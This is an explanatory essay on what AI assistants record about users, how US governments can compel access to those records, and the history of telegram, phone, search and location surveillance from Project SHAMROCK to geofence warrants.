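# AI assistants as a means of state surveillance, and the risk of concentrated power

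## What AI assistants record and how governments can get it

An AI assistant, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini or Anthropic's Claude, is a conversational system built on a language model. People use assistants to write letters and fix code, but also to talk through symptoms, debts, marriages and politics. The company or agency that runs the assistant (the provider) usually keeps these conversations in a form that its staff and software can read.

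Police can obtain some of the records AI assistants keep, and in the United States they already do. A warrant for one suspect's chats is fairly familiar. The larger fear is that a government could search everyone's conversations, learn who opposes it and use that knowledge to stay in power. This outcome is usually called power concentration, a lasting shift of control over a society to a small group that others can no longer check or remove. How realistic the fear is depends to a surprising degree on what providers record and whose approval a government needs to see it.

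### The records one conversation leaves

Take an invented but ordinary case. A graduate student living in the United States on a visa opens an assistant on her phone and asks whether a lump in her neck needs a doctor. Then she asks whether an arrest at Saturday's protest could cost her the visa, and uploads a photo of it so that the assistant can check the dates. The whole exchange takes ten minutes. Going by what the large providers publish about their own practices, it could leave behind:

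- Her prompts, the assistant's replies and the photo. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) adds the "thinking steps" that the model produces on the way to an answer.
- Saved memories, which are short notes that the software stores for use in later chats ("is in the US on a student visa").
- Inferred traits. Google generates what it calls "personalised insights" from past chats, and OpenAI estimates users' ages.
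- Account and payment data. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) lists name, contact details, date of birth, payment information and transaction history.
- Connection data: her network (IP) address, device identifiers, the time of each request and her rough location, or her exact location if she has allowed it.
- Safety flags, if an automatic filter decides that the chat breaks the rules. A question about a protest should not trip one. When something does, Anthropic keeps the chat for up to two years and the filter's scores for up to seven, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*

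Saved memories are the least familiar item on this list and the one users control least. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 ChatGPT memories donated by 80 people who had requested their data under European privacy law. ChatGPT had created 96% of the memories without an explicit request. About 28% contained personal data as European law defines it, and 52% contained psychological information, such as a fear of failure over career decisions. More than a third of the participants had health information in memory, although OpenAI had said in its documentation that the system was trained not to save sensitive details unasked. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because a language model labelled the memories, and it agreed with human annotators on personal data only 74% of the time.

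OpenAI now states that it does not process sensitive data "for the purpose of inferring characteristics about you". This promise covers only the purpose of the processing, so it still allows a memory that records what the student typed. OpenAI confirms in its health privacy policy that health conversations can create memories for later chats.

Users also cannot see everything an assistant has retained. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) tested five assistants that summer by having invented users with 83 personal attributes chat with them, then asking the assistants what they knew. ChatGPT had retained 67 of the 83 attributes from ordinary conversation, without being asked to remember anything, and Claude had retained 26. On average, the memory pages that users can view showed about 21 percentage points fewer attributes than specific questions revealed. After the researchers deleted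 everything they could, the leakage rate under direct questioning was still about 27% for ChatGPT, compared with under 1% for Claude and zero for Gemini. The details ChatGPT still revealed included a work-visa approval and a bowel disease. Because the researchers could only question the systems from outside, they could not tell where the remaining data was stored or whether the company would have found it when responding to a court.

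### What agents add

An agent is an assistant that can act in the user's accounts. If the student lets one read her email to find the clinic's letter, it can also read messages from people who never agreed to talk to an assistant, perhaps including whoever is organising the protest.

Google says it may collect call and message logs, contacts, screen content, and cookies from a remote browser that hold the user's website logins through Gemini. ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI has since withdrawn, took screenshots of its browser window. OpenAI kept them until the user deleted the chat, and for up to 90 days afterward. The agent's successor keeps its own cookies and signed-in sessions, according to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*.

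Agents can also send copies of personal information to other people. In a proof of concept, Jarin and colleagues let Gemini send email, and it disclosed 59 of the 83 attributes to an outside recipient at least once, including a home address and a student visa status. The police can then demand those copies from the recipient's email company.

Some newer designs keep the record on the user's own machine. OpenAI's Computer History, released in August 2026, logs clicks, typing and switches between apps on a Mac. 9to5Mac reported that it is off by default. It replaced OpenAI's *Chronicle*, which relied on screenshots. According to IT Brief New Zealand, OpenAI processes the events on its servers but does not keep them afterwards "unless required by law", and the resulting memory files stay on the Mac, where the feature does not encrypt them. To get those files, an investigator would usually need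 the Mac itself.

### Kept, readable and linked to a person

A government cannot get everything that passes through an assistant. *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence* (Abdalla, 2026) reports a discussion at the Global Network Initiative, a coalition of technology companies and civil-society groups, where the technologist Matt O'Shaughnessy pointed out that disclosure depends on whether the company retains the data and can link it to a particular user. The company must also be able to read the data, which strong encryption can prevent.

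Google deletes saved Gemini activity after 18 months by default and keeps even temporary chats linked to the user's account for 72 hours. It keeps chats that its human reviewers have seen for up to three years, but disconnects them from the account. A demand for a student's account should therefore miss the reviewed copy, though a chat containing a picture of her visa would still be fairly easy to attribute to her. OpenAI and Anthropic both remove deleted chats within 30 days, with exceptions for safety and legal duties.

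Those exceptions let governments extend how long a chat is kept. Under the Stored Communications Act, the 1986 American law on when providers may or must disclose stored communications, an investigator can ask a company to preserve an account's data before any judge has approved a search. OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy* (2026) commits the company to preserving the data for 90 days if the request is valid, and for another 90 if the request is extended. A chat due to be deleted next week can therefore be kept while the investigator seeks a warrant.

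### Why a chat log differs from a search log

If the student had used a search engine, the log would contain a few short queries, such as "neck lump", "protest Saturday" and "visa arrest", and an investigator could guess at her reasons. In the chat, she states her reasons to get a better answer. The assistant may then ask how long she has had the lump or whether police have arrested her before. Her replies are also logged, including details such as her arrest history that she would be unlikely to type into a search engine.

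*Brief of Eight Law Professors as Amici Curiae in Support of Petitioner* (2026), filed with the US Supreme Court in a case about phone-location searches, argues that a chatbot, unlike a diary, adapts to its user's thoughts and draws out more of them. The brief also raises the concern that these conversations could be misread. People use assistants for role play, exaggeration and curiosity, and a paragraph of crime fiction can look like a plan for a crime when read out of context.

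It is less clear whether people confide more in a machine than in a person. *Digital Confessions* (Croes and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 286 participants talked with either a human or a chatbot that showed either high or low empathy. Participants reported equally intimate disclosure to humans and chatbots, though they feared judgment less from the chatbot and trusted the human more. The professors cite this experiment for the claim that lifelike chatbots encourage private disclosures, which slightly overstates its findings. A later experiment suggests that people confide less in a machine. *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) reports that people revealed more when researchers told them the chatbot was a person.

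Croes and colleagues also found, perhaps more tellingly, that perceived anonymity was the only factor with a direct effect on how intimate the disclosures were. People open up when they feel anonymous, but a logged-in account with a payment card attached is not anonymous. So chat logs can be unusually revealing even if people are only as candid with machines as they are with each other, because the conversations are written and long.

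### The legal instruments

American law sorts a provider's records into content and non-content data. Content is what the user and the assistant said, and the government generally needs a warrant to get it. Non-content data covers account details such as the user's name, payment information and login addresses.

Congress wrote the Stored Communications Act long before people used AI assistants, so a prompt may not count as a communication under it. The Stanford legal scholar Riana Pfefferkorn argues in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that it does. Courts have treated traffic between a browser and a website as electronic communication for over twenty years, and have counted search queries as contents. Prompts and replies seem to be the same kind of thing. A federal agent also cited the Act when applying for a warrant to OpenAI, though Pfefferkorn concedes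 that the agent may just have reused an email template.

Saved memories and safety scores are harder to classify as content or non-content. The Act's definition of contents includes information about the "substance, purport, or meaning" of a communication, which seems to cover a saved note that says "worried about arrest at protest". It is less clear how a court would treat a numerical score from a safety filter. OpenAI's policy for government requests defines neither content nor non-content data.

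In addition to the statute, the Fourth Amendment bans unreasonable searches. But under an exception called the third-party doctrine, people lose constitutional privacy in information they hand to a company. Applied in full, the doctrine would remove constitutional protection from every chat log. Courts have narrowed it. In *Warshak* (2010), a federal appeals court held that people keep a reasonable expectation of privacy in stored email, and in *Carpenter* (2018), the Supreme Court extended protection to phone-location records. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, argues that chat logs deserve the same protection as email.

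Compelled access means disclosure that a government requires through one of the legal demands below. Emergency requests are included because governments can use them to get the same data, although complying with them is voluntary.

| Instrument | Who approves it | What the government must show | What it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subpoena | A prosecutor, grand jury or agency, with no judge beforehand | Relevance to an investigation | Basic account data: name, payment, login times and addresses |
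| Court order under the Stored Communications Act | A judge | Specific facts suggesting that the records matter to a criminal investigation | Further non-content records, such as usage logs |
| Search warrant | A judge | Probable cause, and a particular description of what to search and seize | Content as well |
| National security letter | A senior FBI official, with no judge beforehand | Written certification of relevance to a national security investigation | Subscriber and billing records, usually under a gag order |
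| Foreign intelligence order | The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, sitting in secret | In the traditional form, probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent | Content as well |
| Emergency request | The provider | A danger of death or serious injury | Whatever the provider agrees to release |

In ordinary criminal cases, investigators need more proof for a court order than for a subpoena, and more still for a warrant, and each step lets them obtain more data. The two intelligence instruments are separate from this sequence, and they are powerful partly because they are secret, since a user who never hears of a demand cannot fight it. In 2008 Congress added a broader foreign intelligence authority, Section 702, under which the court approves general procedures and the agencies themselves choose foreign targets located abroad.

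Providers can require more than the statute does, or leave their requirements vague. OpenAI requires a warrant or its equivalent for content. xAI, which makes the Grok assistant, asks in its policy for "appropriate legal process such as a subpoena, court order, or warrant", wording that Pfefferkorn finds more ambiguous.

### Four routes to the data

The most conventional way for a government to get chats is to demand those of a known person. Police name the person, convince a judge they have probable cause, and serve the warrant on the provider. The judge can refuse to issue the warrant. The provider can contest a defective or overbroad warrant but has to obey a valid one. The user can object only if they find out in time. OpenAI promises to notify users before disclosure, except where the law forbids it or in exceptional cases such as emergencies. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists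 146 requests for content in the first half of 2026, a small number for a service of its size.

In a reverse search, investigators start from a place, phrase or event and ask the provider which users match it. American courts are already familiar with geofence warrants, which cover every device recorded in an area during a set time, and keyword warrants, which cover everyone who typed given words into a search engine. A reverse prompt warrant applies the same method to text entered into an AI assistant. If someone smashed a window at a protest on Saturday, police might ask for every user who had asked about the protest that week. The list would include a student who had asked about it in the same chat as an earlier medical question.

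This too needs a judge to approve it and a provider to carry it out. The provider has somewhat stronger grounds to refuse, since OpenAI requires a request to "unambiguously identify the user account(s) at issue". But Pfefferkorn points out that a company able to find one account from one prompt can presumably produce a list of accounts. A provider can also redesign its storage so that it cannot run the search. The people whose chats it searches cannot object, because they do not know about the search.

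In a referral, the provider reports a user to the police without first receiving a legal demand, and no judge is involved. OpenAI reserves the right to share data with authorities if it determines, "in our sole discretion", that someone has broken its terms or the law. American law requires companies that find apparent child sexual abuse material to report it to a national clearinghouse. In other cases the provider is largely free not to report, so whether the student's conversation reaches an officer depends on the provider's rules and its staff's judgment.

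The remaining route is a state-controlled assistant, which a government runs, requires on devices, or can read under domestic law without an independent check. The state does not need consent from anyone outside its reach. A private company may still operate the service, but it cannot lawfully refuse, and the agency does not need a judge's approval to read the log. The student may not be able to avoid using the assistant if the government has put it on every phone or made it the only way to renew a visa.

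## Telegram, telephone and email records, 1945 to 2015

American agencies were copying private messages in bulk long before people confided in AI assistants. Most of the rules that now apply to chat logs, and the gaps in those rules, came from fights over the earlier collections.

### Project SHAMROCK

During the Second World War, military censors could read every international telegram that entered or left the United States. In August 1945, with that power about to lapse, two Army representatives went to New York to ask the telegraph companies to keep supplying foreign governments' messages. *National Security Agency Surveillance Affecting Americans*, a report from the Senate's Church Committee, which investigated the intelligence agencies thirty years later, describes how the companies responded. An official at ITT refused outright, while a vice president at Western Union agreed unless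 the Attorney General ruled the plan illegal. The representatives then went back to ITT and suggested that it "would not desire to be the only non-cooperative company". ITT agreed, RCA joined by October, and all three companies went ahead against their lawyers' advice.

The agents had no warrant, so the companies wanted a promise that they would not be prosecuted. Defense Secretary James Forrestal gave ITT and RCA that assurance in 1947, but warned that he could not bind his successors. In 1948 his office tried to legalise the arrangement, but let the bill drop to avoid a debate on the Senate floor. The next defense secretary repeated the assurances in 1949, and as far as the committee could tell, the companies never asked for them again. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, inherited the programme in 1952.

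For almost two decades, the volume of paper gave ordinary customers some protection. RCA and ITT handed over nearly all their international traffic on paper tape and microfilm, which staff sorted by hand for foreign messages. Several witnesses told the committee that nobody could have searched so much material by content. RCA began storing its traffic on magnetic tape in 1963, and by 1964 NSA computers could check the telegrams against a list of names. The companies had not agreed to anything new and did not know the NSA was picking out Americans. In the programme's last few years, analysts reviewed about 150,000 telegrams a month.

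Other agencies gave the NSA "watch lists" of names to search for in telegrams and other intercepted traffic. In 1967 the Army asked the NSA to look for foreign influence on antiwar and Black Power groups. Over the next six years, about 1,200 American names went onto the civil disturbance list, roughly 950 of them from the FBI. The NSA sent out about 2,000 reports and kept its own name off the most sensitive ones. The committee found no evidence of significant foreign support for the dissidents.

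### Political use

The Church Committee did not show that any president used SHAMROCK telegrams against a rival. Its evidence of political abuse mostly concerns the FBI, whose files and contacts with phone companies gave the White House a similar source of information. The committee's *Political Abuse of Intelligence Information* says that Franklin Roosevelt asked the FBI in 1940 to file the names of people who had sent him critical telegrams. Lyndon Johnson's staff later requested "name checks" on citizens who had wired protests about Vietnam. The FBI ran a name check by searching its existing files without any new investigation, so the White House could receive an unverified allegation years after it was filed.

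Phone records served the same purpose in the last days of the 1968 election. A White House aide asked the FBI late one night whom the Republican candidates had called from Albuquerque. When the FBI's liaison officer balked, President Johnson came on the line and reminded him that the president was commander in chief. The FBI checked the records the next day and found only calls by the staff of Spiro Agnew, the vice-presidential candidate.

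The committee thought the FBI itself benefited most, strengthening its position whichever party held office. Hale Boggs, a leader of the House, said that fear of surveillance could compromise politicians as effectively as surveillance itself. This is probably the closest American example of the concentration of power that people now fear from chat logs, although elections continued and the Senate eventually exposed the abuse.

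SHAMROCK ended in May 1975, while the committee was investigating. The NSA explained that the telegrams had lost their value and that the risk of exposure had grown. According to Democracy Now!, Congress responded to the committee's work by passing the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, which created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court.

### Three rulings on what a company knows

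While the agencies were reading telegrams, the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Katz v. United States* (1967). FBI agents had recorded a gambler's calls with a device on the outside of a phone booth, and the government argued that they had never entered the booth. The Court answered that the Fourth Amendment "protects people, not places", and that someone who shuts the door and pays for a call can expect privacy. The agents had recorded only the suspect, and only briefly, but the Court overturned his conviction because the agents had set those limits themselves instead of having a judge set them beforehand.

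*Katz* did not protect anything a person "knowingly exposes to the public", and two later rulings greatly widened that exception. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), Treasury agents had subpoenaed the bank records of a Georgia man with an untaxed whiskey distillery, and the banks did not tell him. The Supreme Court held that the records belonged to the banks, and that a depositor takes the risk that the bank will pass on what he reveals. It did not matter that he had shared the information for a limited purpose, or that federal law obliged the banks to keep it.

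In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Court applied this reasoning to the telephone. Police suspected Michael Lee Smith of robbing a woman and then making threatening calls to her. Without a warrant, they had the phone company install a pen register, which records the numbers someone dials but not the conversation. It recorded a call to the victim on the first day. The Court ruled 5–3 that Smith had voluntarily given the number to the company. Smith had argued that automatic equipment, unlike a human operator, keeps only what the company programs it to record. The majority replied that the equipment was just the modern counterpart of the operator, and that whether the company chose to keep a record made no constitutional difference.

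If disclosure to a machine counts as disclosure to its owner, a prompt that no employee reads could lose protection too. But *Smith* concerned the numbers dialled from one robber's telephone, not his conversations, and both *Smith* and *Miller* involved a single suspect and a short period. The *Miller* opinion distinguishes its narrow subpoenas from a wide-ranging inquiry into people's personal affairs at the executive's unreviewed discretion. Government lawyers nevertheless later relied on *Smith* to defend collecting almost everyone's call records.

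### Email gets a statute, then a warrant

Congress gave bank customers notice and a chance to object in the Right to Financial Privacy Act, which the privacy group EPIC calls "essentially a reaction" to *Miller*. The Senate Judiciary Committee later warned that information held by a computer company might also lack constitutional protection, and that the company could do little to resist a demand for it (U.S. Senate, 1986). Congress modelled the Stored Communications Act on the banking law.

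The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 required the government to get a warrant for messages stored for 180 days or less, but a subpoena or court order could be enough for older ones. This distinction was reasonable when storage was expensive and an email left on a server for six months looked abandoned, but it made much less sense once people kept years of correspondence online.

Federal agents investigating the supplement seller Steven Warshak for fraud obtained about 27,000 of his emails from his internet provider without a warrant. He learned of this more than a year later. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), a federal appeals court held that the agents had violated the Fourth Amendment and that the Stored Communications Act was unconstitutional to the extent that it allowed them to obtain the emails without a warrant. The court still let prosecutors use the emails because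 the agents had relied on the Act in good faith. The ruling bound federal courts in only four states, but large email providers soon required warrants nationwide before handing over the contents of emails.

The reasoning in *Warshak* applies less clearly to AI assistants than to email. The court distinguished *Miller* partly because a bank uses a depositor's information in its own business, while an email provider only carries a message to somebody else. An assistant's provider does not pass the message to anyone else, because its own software composes the reply. The court also said that a contract might defeat the expectation of privacy if the provider announced that it would "audit, inspect, and monitor" the emails, and assistant providers openly scan chats for safety. A prosecutor could use both points to argue that *Warshak* covers only email. Neither is decisive, because a chat is as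 intimate as a letter and the court also gave weight to intimacy.

### Bulk telephone records under Section 215

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush secretly authorised the NSA to collect telephone records in bulk and to intercept some international calls and emails without court orders. The phone companies cooperated at the government's request. When newspapers exposed part of the programme in late 2005, some of the companies wanted a court order to protect them, much as the telegraph companies had wanted the Attorney General's assurance. In May 2006 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court issued one under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which covered records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. The government argued that all the records were relevant because the few it needed were among them.

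The system worked as follows:

1. The court ordered certain companies to hand over nearly all their call records every day. The records contained numbers, times and durations, but no conversations. The court renewed the order about every ninety days, according to the official overview in Barnold Law's *PCLOB on NSA metadata collection* (2014).
2. The NSA stored the records for five years.
3. An analyst who had reasonable suspicion that a number was linked to terrorism asked a designated NSA official, not a judge, to approve it as a "seed".
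4. Software listed everyone the seed had been in contact with, then their contacts, then the contacts of those contacts. Each step is a "hop".
5. The results went into a second database, which trained analysts could search without meeting the suspicion test again.

Suppose each number has 100 contacts, with no overlap. The first hop reaches 100 numbers, the second 100 × 100 = 10,000, and the third 100 × 100 × 100 = 1,000,000. One suspect's number therefore leads to 1,010,100 others. In practice, shared contacts lower the total, while a busy shop or a helpline can raise it. The NSA used only about 300 starting numbers, or seeds, in 2012, but three hops from them could expose the records of a large part of the country. President Obama dropped the third hop in January 2014, which cuts the total in this example by 99%, to 10,100. He also had the court start approving seeds.

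In 2009 the government told the court that the NSA had been checking each day's new records against an "alert list" of 17,835 numbers, of which only 1,935 had passed the suspicion test. The court had been renewing the programme for almost three years based on an inaccurate description.

### Section 702 and Yahoo's secret case

Congress gave the interception of calls and emails a legal basis through a temporary law in 2007 and Section 702 in 2008. Unlike Section 215, Section 702 covers the content of communications. Every year the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence submit rules for choosing targets and handling what the agencies collect, and the court reviews them. Under those rules, an NSA analyst picks a foreigner who is reasonably likely to be abroad and to have foreign intelligence information, and enters that person's email address or other identifier. The government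 then directs the provider to hand over messages to and from that account. In a second form of collection, telecommunications companies pick out messages as they cross the internet's main cables.

When Americans write to a target, their messages also enter the database, which the agencies call "incidental" collection. FBI agents could later search the database for an American's name without a warrant, and these searches have been the main dispute about Section 702 ever since.

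Yahoo refused to comply with its first directives under the 2007 law and argued that they violated its users' Fourth Amendment rights. The secret court ruled against it in April 2008. While Yahoo appealed, the government asked for fines of $250,000 a day, doubling every week. At that rate Yahoo would have owed about $1.8 billion after ten weeks. It began handing over data in May and lost its appeal in August, when the review court held that foreign intelligence surveillance of this kind needed no warrant. The published version of the opinion left out Yahoo's name, and the company could not tell its users about the challenge until the government declassified its role in 2013. The threatened fines became public in 2014.

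### Exposure and reform

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists the court order that required a Verizon subsidiary to hand over all its call records, along with slides about data collection from Microsoft, Yahoo, Google, Facebook, Apple and others. Officials defended the programmes, which they said had helped to stop dozens of terrorist plots.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency with access to classified files, reported in January 2014 that the telephone programme had "shown minimal value in safeguarding the nation from terrorism". It could not identify one threat to the United States in which the records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation. It also found "no instance in which the program directly contributed to the discovery" of an unknown plot (quoted by Free Government Information). In one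 case in seven years, the records had arguably helped to identify an unknown suspect, a San Diego taxi driver who had sent money to a Somali militant group. By three votes to two, the Board called the programme unlawful and recommended ending it.

The government's best argument was that a single database could quickly close a gap that had existed before 2001. One of the hijackers had phoned a safe house in Yemen from San Diego, and the NSA had intercepted the calls without realising that he was in the United States. Officials also said that finding no American contacts was useful because it let the FBI concentrate elsewhere. The two dissenting members, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, thought it was a mistake to judge the programme only by the plots it had stopped.

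The majority replied that the agencies had missed the hijacker because they failed to share what they knew, and that the FBI could get a suspect's records through ordinary demands. The majority's position seems stronger. The insurance argument would justify collecting almost anything, although seven years without a clear success cannot prove that the database would never have helped. The Board judged Section 702 much more favourably that July. It credited surveillance of individual foreign targets with the first lead in about thirty terrorism cases, which suggests that it did not object to the telephone programme out of a general dislike of surveillance.

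The collection continued despite the finding that it had little value, and in February 2015 the Board's recommendation was still "not implemented" (Common Dreams, 2015). That May, a federal appeals court in New York ruled in *ACLU v. Clapper* that Section 215 had never authorised the programme, because "relevant" could not cover a stockpile of everyone's records for investigations that did not yet exist. The judges did not rule on the constitutional question, so *Smith* remained in force.

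In June Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act. The phone companies kept the records, and the NSA needed the court's approval to request records within two hops of a specific number or similar identifier. This ended the collection of everyone's call records, but two-hop requests still produced a large number of them. In 2017 the NSA received about 534 million call records, including duplicates, from orders covering 40 targets. The Act barely changed Section 702.

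### Why the collections lasted

Because these programmes were secret, the people most likely to object struggled to challenge them. In February 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to Section 702 because the lawyers and journalists who brought it could not prove that the government had intercepted their messages. Four months later Snowden leaked the Verizon order, which allowed the ACLU, a Verizon customer, to get a ruling on the telephone programme. Even the Senate had trouble investigating SHAMROCK. The NSA at first offered to brief only two senators, and the telegraph companies had decided from the start to keep no documents, according to the Church Committee (1975).

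Cooperation was also much safer than refusal. The telegraph companies were never prosecuted, and in 2008 Congress gave the phone companies retroactive protection from lawsuits over their help after 2001. Yahoo, by contrast, went to court and faced fines that could have ruined it. Informal arrangements also continued after the people involved no longer knew how they had been agreed. In 1968 a Western Union International vice president found an NSA microfilm machine in the transmission room, and the company's president told employees to find out who owned it and what the arrangement was. The NSA's courier said he was from the Defense Department and did not know the basis for the arrangement. The company continued to supply one country's telegrams until 1972.

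Agencies rarely used the data only for its original purpose. Until 1974 the NSA held files on about 75,000 Americans, often because their names had appeared in intercepted messages. The Church Committee accepted that the NSA had built the files for legitimate foreign intelligence work. But for at least thirteen years CIA employees used them without NSA supervision, and one recalled looking up civil rights and antiwar leaders. The NSA eventually destroyed the files because they were not worth the time, money and storage space.

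## Search queries and phone locations, 2006 to 2025

The NSA gathered telephone records in secret and kept them in its own database. Later, ordinary prosecutors and police began asking internet companies for records about people they had no reason to suspect, and the companies ran the searches for them.

### Search logs in court and in public

The Justice Department made one early demand for search records to help it defend a law, not to solve a crime. The law, the Child Online Protection Act of 1998, was meant to keep sexual material away from minors, and the department wanted to measure how well filtering software worked. It subpoenaed Google, AOL, Yahoo and Microsoft for lists of web addresses and the text of people's searches. It wanted every query typed into Google in June and July 2005. The other three companies appear to have complied, but Google refused.

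By the time of the hearing in March 2006, the department had cut its request to 50,000 web addresses and 5,000 queries, with no names attached. Judge James Ware ordered Google to hand over the addresses but not the queries. Google's lawyer Nicole Wong (2006) called this "a clear victory for our users", which overstated the result. The ruling, *Gonzales v. Google, Inc* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2006), rests on the rules for evidence in civil cases. Ware thought the queries would mostly duplicate the addresses, so they were not worth the damage to users' trust in Google. He also thought that Google's privacy policy gave users no reasonable expectation that it would keep unnamed queries from the government. He declined to say how he would have ruled on the original two-month demand.

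Neither side had said much about users' privacy, so Ware raised it himself. People sometimes search for their own names, and he imagined a name typed next to "third trimester abortion san jose". He also worried about what officials would do if they found "bomb placement white house" in a file they had obtained to study filters. A department spokesman had already told *Newsweek* that he assumed officials would pass anything alarming to the proper authorities.

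The department had argued that the text of a query alone would not identify anyone. That August, AOL posted search logs on its research website, with each account name replaced by a number. The logs contained 21,011,340 queries from 657,426 accounts over three months, according to a complaint by the World Privacy Forum (2006). *AOL Releases Massive Amount of Search Data* (Schneier, 2006) quotes the *New York Times* report on user 4417749, who had searched for landscapers in Lilburn, Georgia, homes sold in one subdivision and several people named Arnold. The reporters soon found Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow, who told them, "Those are my searches." An AOL spokesman called the release "a screw-up", according to eWEEK's *AOL Screw-up Causes Search Data Spill*.

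This did not quite refute the government's argument, because the department had asked for queries that were not linked to one another. Arnold could be identified because AOL had labeled all her searches with the same number. Police would later receive phone locations in much the same form, with a number in place of each name. The *Times* also reported that Arnold often looked up her friends' medical problems. Anyone who read the log without talking to her could easily have thought the illnesses were her own.

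### What *Carpenter* left open

A mobile phone connects to nearby masts many times a day, and the phone company logs each connection. In *Carpenter v. United States*, the FBI had the phone numbers of several robbery suspects and obtained 127 days of one man's location records. It used a court order under the Stored Communications Act, which requires less than probable cause. The government argued that the third-party doctrine applied because he had shared his location with the phone company.

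The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that the government had conducted a search under the Fourth Amendment when it obtained a suspect's phone location records. It reasoned that people do not really choose to share these records, because a phone creates them automatically and modern life is hardly possible without one. Months of movements also reveal a great deal about someone's family, politics and religion.

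But the justices called their decision narrow. They held that getting seven days of records was a search, but said they "need not decide" whether police could freely get records for a shorter period (quoted in Lexipol's *Carpenter v. United States, S.Ct. (2018)*). They also expressed no view on tower dumps, in which a phone company lists every phone that connected to a particular mast during a set time. It was therefore unclear whether *Carpenter*, which protected a suspect whom police had tracked for months, also protected thousands of people whom police had located for an hour.

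Lower courts then disagreed about whether tower dumps invade privacy. The Congressional Research Service's *Reverse Warrants and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) describes a federal court in Michigan that found no privacy interest in five hours of tower-dump data, because five hours is much shorter than seven days. Another federal court thought a tower dump amounted to near-perfect surveillance "of a population at a moment in time", but still let prosecutors use the evidence.

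### How Google answered a geofence warrant

Google had better location data than the phone companies. Its optional Location History feature combined GPS with signals from Wi-Fi networks, Bluetooth devices and phone masts, and could place a phone within about twenty metres. In October 2018 roughly 592 million people had it switched on, about a third of Google's users. The *New York Times* article *Tracking phones, Google is a dragnet for the police* reported that investigators said they had sent geofence warrants only to Google, and that Apple said it could not run such searches.

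The earliest requests copied tower dumps and asked Google to identify everyone in an area. Google responded by devising a procedure of its own, which it described in a 2019 court brief reprinted in *Joint Appendix, Volume I* (2026):

1. **Anonymised list.** Police got a warrant for an area and a period of time. Google could not know in advance who had been there, so its software checked the stored coordinates of every user who had the feature on. It gave police a list of matching devices, with a number in place of each name, along with their locations, the times and a margin of error.
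2. **Narrowing.** Police picked the devices that interested them. Google could then have to supply more locations for those devices, from outside the original area and hours. In one case, the extra data covered 30 minutes on either side.
3. **Unmasking.** Police chose again, and Google gave them the names and email addresses on those accounts.

The second step covered fewer people but let police see more about each of them. A location trail from a crime scene to somebody's front door can identify that person before Google provides a name, much as Arnold's searches identified her.

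This was still more restrained than the NSA's telephone programme, because a judge approved each warrant at the start and most of the records never left Google. Judicial control after that varied. The Congressional Research Service contrasts postal inspectors who relied on one warrant for all three steps with a Minnesota detective who obtained another before identifying anyone.

Police adopted geofence warrants quickly. The number served on Google rose from 982 in 2018 to 8,396 in 2019 and 11,554 in 2020, according to beSpacific's *Google says geofence warrants make up one-quarter of all US demands* (2021). Google said in its 2019 brief that the 2018 figure was more than 1,500% higher than the year before, which implies at most about 60 warrants in 2017. Federal agencies accounted for only 4% of the total, so most came from state and local police. Google's transparency report, quoted in The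 Markup's *Thousands of Geofence Warrants Appear to Be Missing* (2021), put geofence warrants at "more than 25% of all warrants we receive in the United States". Apple reported only 36 geofence warrants in 2022.

These numbers do not reveal how many people the searches affected, since one warrant could cover a single driveway or half a town.

### Zachary McCoy and Jorge Molina

In March 2019 Zachary McCoy went cycling around his neighbourhood in Gainesville, Florida, recording the ride with a fitness app on his Android phone. He passed a burgled house three times in an hour. The following January, Google emailed to tell him that the police wanted his data. "There was absolutely nothing that tied Zack to this at all," his lawyer said in The Markup's *What Are Geofence Warrants?* (2020), apart from Google's record of him on the street. The police asked for everything in his Google account,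 including his use of Gmail and YouTube, according to a Supreme Court brief by the Innocence Project (2026), which works to free wrongly convicted people.

Jorge Molina's case was much worse. In March 2018 someone in a white Honda shot and killed Joseph Knight outside his apartment in Avondale, Arizona. A week later the police had no leads, so they sent Google a geofence warrant covering the car's route. Google returned four accounts, including Molina's, and whoever was using it had searched for "shooting in Avondale" that night. Molina also owned a white Honda. In December police arrested him at work and told him they knew "one hundred percent, without a doubt" that his phone had been at the scene.

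Molina had been at home, two miles away. Phoenix New Times' *Avondale Man Sues After Google Data Leads to Wrongful Arrest for Murder* reports that a friend said goodbye to him and got into an Uber one minute before the shooting. His stepfather sometimes drove the Honda and had been using one of Molina's old phones, which was still signed in to his accounts. According to Molina's lawsuit, the detective told a prosecutor the day after the arrest that Molina was "highly unlikely" to be the killer. Police still named him as the suspect in a press release. He spent six days in jail and lost his job, and then his car.

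Google's data may well have been right about where the phone was. Police in California later arrested the stepfather in connection with Knight's murder. The detectives' mistake was to assume that Molina was wherever his Google account was in use. They already had reason to doubt this, because their records showed that Google had once placed him at a retirement community when his debit card was being used at a Walmart across town.

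The Innocence Project says the true number of such wrongful arrests is unknown, partly because courts often seal the warrants.

### The case for reverse searches

Detectives often turn to reverse searches when they have a serious crime and no suspect. In February 2023 somebody shot Jose Manuel Caceres-Murillo outside his home in Durham, North Carolina, as he left for work. According to The Star's *How cellphone records, tracking data and a stolen car* (2025), a tower dump turned up the number of a phone that had been at the scene and in two other towns where a car tied to the killing had been. Police charged a 24-year-old man with murder. Hundreds of phones may be near one house on a weekday morning, but very few will also have been in the other two places, so a match across all three is much less likely to be a coincidence. It still cannot show who was carrying the phone, as Molina's case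 illustrates.

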